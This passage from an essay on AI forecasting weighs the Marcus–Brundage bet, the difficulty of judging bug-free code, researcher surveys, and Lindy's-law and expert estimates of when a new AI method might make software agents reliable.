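In *25 Predictions for 2025* (2025), Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judged him right and thought that AI could perhaps pass the reading task. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus agreed and added that perhaps no system had solved any. By mid-2026 he expected no human-level AI this decade, and he wrote in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* (2026) that it wasn't even close, though he was judging AI in general rather than the software task. Brundage predicted in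 2025 that something clearly superhuman in most respects would exist by the end of 2027.

The judges will have trouble with the word "bug-free", for reasons that apply to people's code as well:

- Tests can't demonstrate that a program has no faults. If 3,000 independent inputs, chosen to resemble real use, all produce correct results, the judges can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Bun's test suite made 1.4 million checks and still missed 19 regressions.
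- A plain-language specification leaves cases open, such as the exchange rate for refunds, and the judges would have to decide whether the system's choice is a bug.
- Few human programs would pass. Suppose that good engineers leave one fault per thousand lines, and that faults occur independently. A program of 10,000 lines then has ten on average, and the chance that it has none is about 1 in 22,000.
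- "Reliably" needs a number. To show with 95% confidence that a system succeeds at least 80% of the time, the judges would need to see 14 successes in a row.

The bet's mathematical task, which requires a system to convert published proofs into a form that a computer can verify, once had a similar problem. After a mathematician raised concerns, the parties set a concrete test of 20 papers from different areas, all of which the system must convert. The software task has no such test, but the judges could make one by giving the same 20 specifications to a system and to professional teams, then having independent testers spend equal time looking for faults in each set of programs.

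Even a clear verdict would not settle the larger question, because the task is to build a program rather than modify one. A system could write 10,000 excellent lines from a description and still miss the nightly report in a program 50 times as large. Brundage could also win the bet without the software task, because eight tasks are enough.

### Asking the field

A survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. AGI is a much harder goal than reliably modifying large programs, so a respondent could doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still expect it to be enough for that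 narrower task.

The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous. One respondent might include reinforcement learning on month-long tasks, while another might include only larger models and more training text. The researchers also answered before agents built the C compiler or ported Bun. A more useful survey would describe the engineering-complexity milestone, list the kinds of change that count as extending current approaches, and ask how likely those changes alone are to reach the milestone by a given year.

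Taylor's collection of individual opinions about what comes next isn't a representative sample. The reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton said that in more than a decade, large language models will not represent the leading edge of AI. By contrast, Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, said that transformers (the network design behind today's language models), large-scale pre-training and reasoning are the fundamental ideas, and that there will be no new trends beyond them in 2035. Both looked at the same progress over roughly the same period, so they disagree mostly about the nature of the problem, and more of the usual benchmark results are unlikely to settle it.

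### How long would a new method take?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander disputes the common assumption that AGI must be far away if current models lack something essential. His reasoning also applies to reliable software agents. He lists the advances that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning in 2010, transformers in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. He argues that critics such as LeCun and Marcus mostly think the field went wrong at the transformer or at deep learning, so AGI may need another advance about as large as one of these.

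To estimate the wait, he uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a given time will on average last about as long again. The law has an exact form that reproduces his numbers. If the last advance of a given size came a years ago, and today is equally likely to be any point in the interval before the next one, the chance that the wait exceeds s years is

a / (a + s).

| Last advance of this size | Years ago | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
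|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 6 years |
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander gives only the 25% and 50% figures for transformers and deep learning. He notes that even a sceptic who thinks an advance as large as one of those is needed should therefore see a 25% chance of it within three to five years, about when believers in language models expect AGI. The row for reasoning matters more for software, because a training signal for program changes that take a month might be an advance about as large as reasoning.

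He also expects little delay between discovery and use. ChatGPT appeared five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. As long as scaling works, companies have no reason to risk an alternative. If it stops working, they will spend a few months trying existing proposals, and then continue where they left off.

The formula gives a one-in-four chance that the next advance as large as the transformer will take more than 27 years. There has been at least one long gap before. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron (an early network with several layers), the formula would have given a 50% chance of another advance by 1985, but the next one on Alexander's own list came in 2010.

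Alexander regards Lindy's law as an upper bound, because the number of AI researchers is growing fast and AI will soon help them. Lifland and Jurkovic, however, assumed that computing power for training would grow at half its earlier rate from 2029, because companies couldn't keep raising their spending so quickly. They also assumed that the research workforce would grow more slowly if no superhuman coder had arrived by about 2028. If a new method isn't found before then, the search could slow just when the method becomes necessary.

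The next big advance may also solve a different problem. A new architecture could learn more from each token but still keep its weights fixed after release, so the agent would start with no more knowledge of the billing program than before. Marcus expects AGI to need several breakthroughs, and waiting for a particular set of them takes longer than waiting for any one. Existing computing power doesn't solve every problem of scale either. A method that learns from month-long projects would still need those projects and a way to score them.

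Alexander's account of how companies respond assumes that they will notice when scaling fails. But scaling could keep raising most scores while agents stay unreliable at long sequences of changes. Companies would then have no obvious moment to switch methods. They don't have to wait for one, though, and Anthropic has said that it is already working on continual learning.

### Steady progress or a missing idea

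Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI safety, argued in 2025 that the current approach was nearing its limits. Ruthenis expected reinforcement learning to make models reliable in particular environments where results are easy to check, but not to generalise far beyond them. More training would extend the length of tasks that agents could manage only gradually and at steeply rising cost, because the models would never learn a general procedure for staying on course. Overcoming this would require one or more new ideas, which might be anything from a small adjustment to the present architecture to an entirely different one.

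Ruthenis's dates aren't far from Alexander's. In a prediction that Taylor records, Ruthenis thought the decisive advance quite likely wouldn't come before 2030 and might come well into the 2030s, but probably not much later. Elsewhere Ruthenis described this as a rough estimate based on the number and size of the ideas that seemed to be missing. But Alexander expects progress to continue at about the same rate whether or not language models reach a limit, while Ruthenis expects it to level off and then jump.

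The dispute rests partly on how technology advances. Ruthenis argued that inventors don't reach qualitatively new things by small steps, and that nobody got the aeroplane by improving carriages. A critic replied that participants in a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible had cut the training time 15-fold with 21 innovations, none of which was a breakthrough by itself. The critic added that a graph of language models' prediction error over the years shows no sudden drop when transformers appeared, and at most a change in slope. If the missing ability to modify large programs reliably is similar, companies may acquire it through many modest improvements, and people will argue afterwards about whether those improvements amounted to a new method.

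METR's 50% time horizons have since risen from one hour to at least 16 hours in little over a year, much more than the slight extension Ruthenis forecast. Ruthenis's forecast that the gains would stay close to work with easily checked results has held up better, since METR still finds models weaker on tasks that require judgement.

Byrnes says the next paradigm is "probably 5 to 25 years" away and stresses that nobody knows, while Sutskever expects AI that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, averages his impressions to about a decade. Byrnes's range nearly matches the middle half of the Lindy's law distribution for an advance as large as the transformer, 3 to 27 years. The agreement is weak support for either, because neither estimate is based on what the missing method would have to do.
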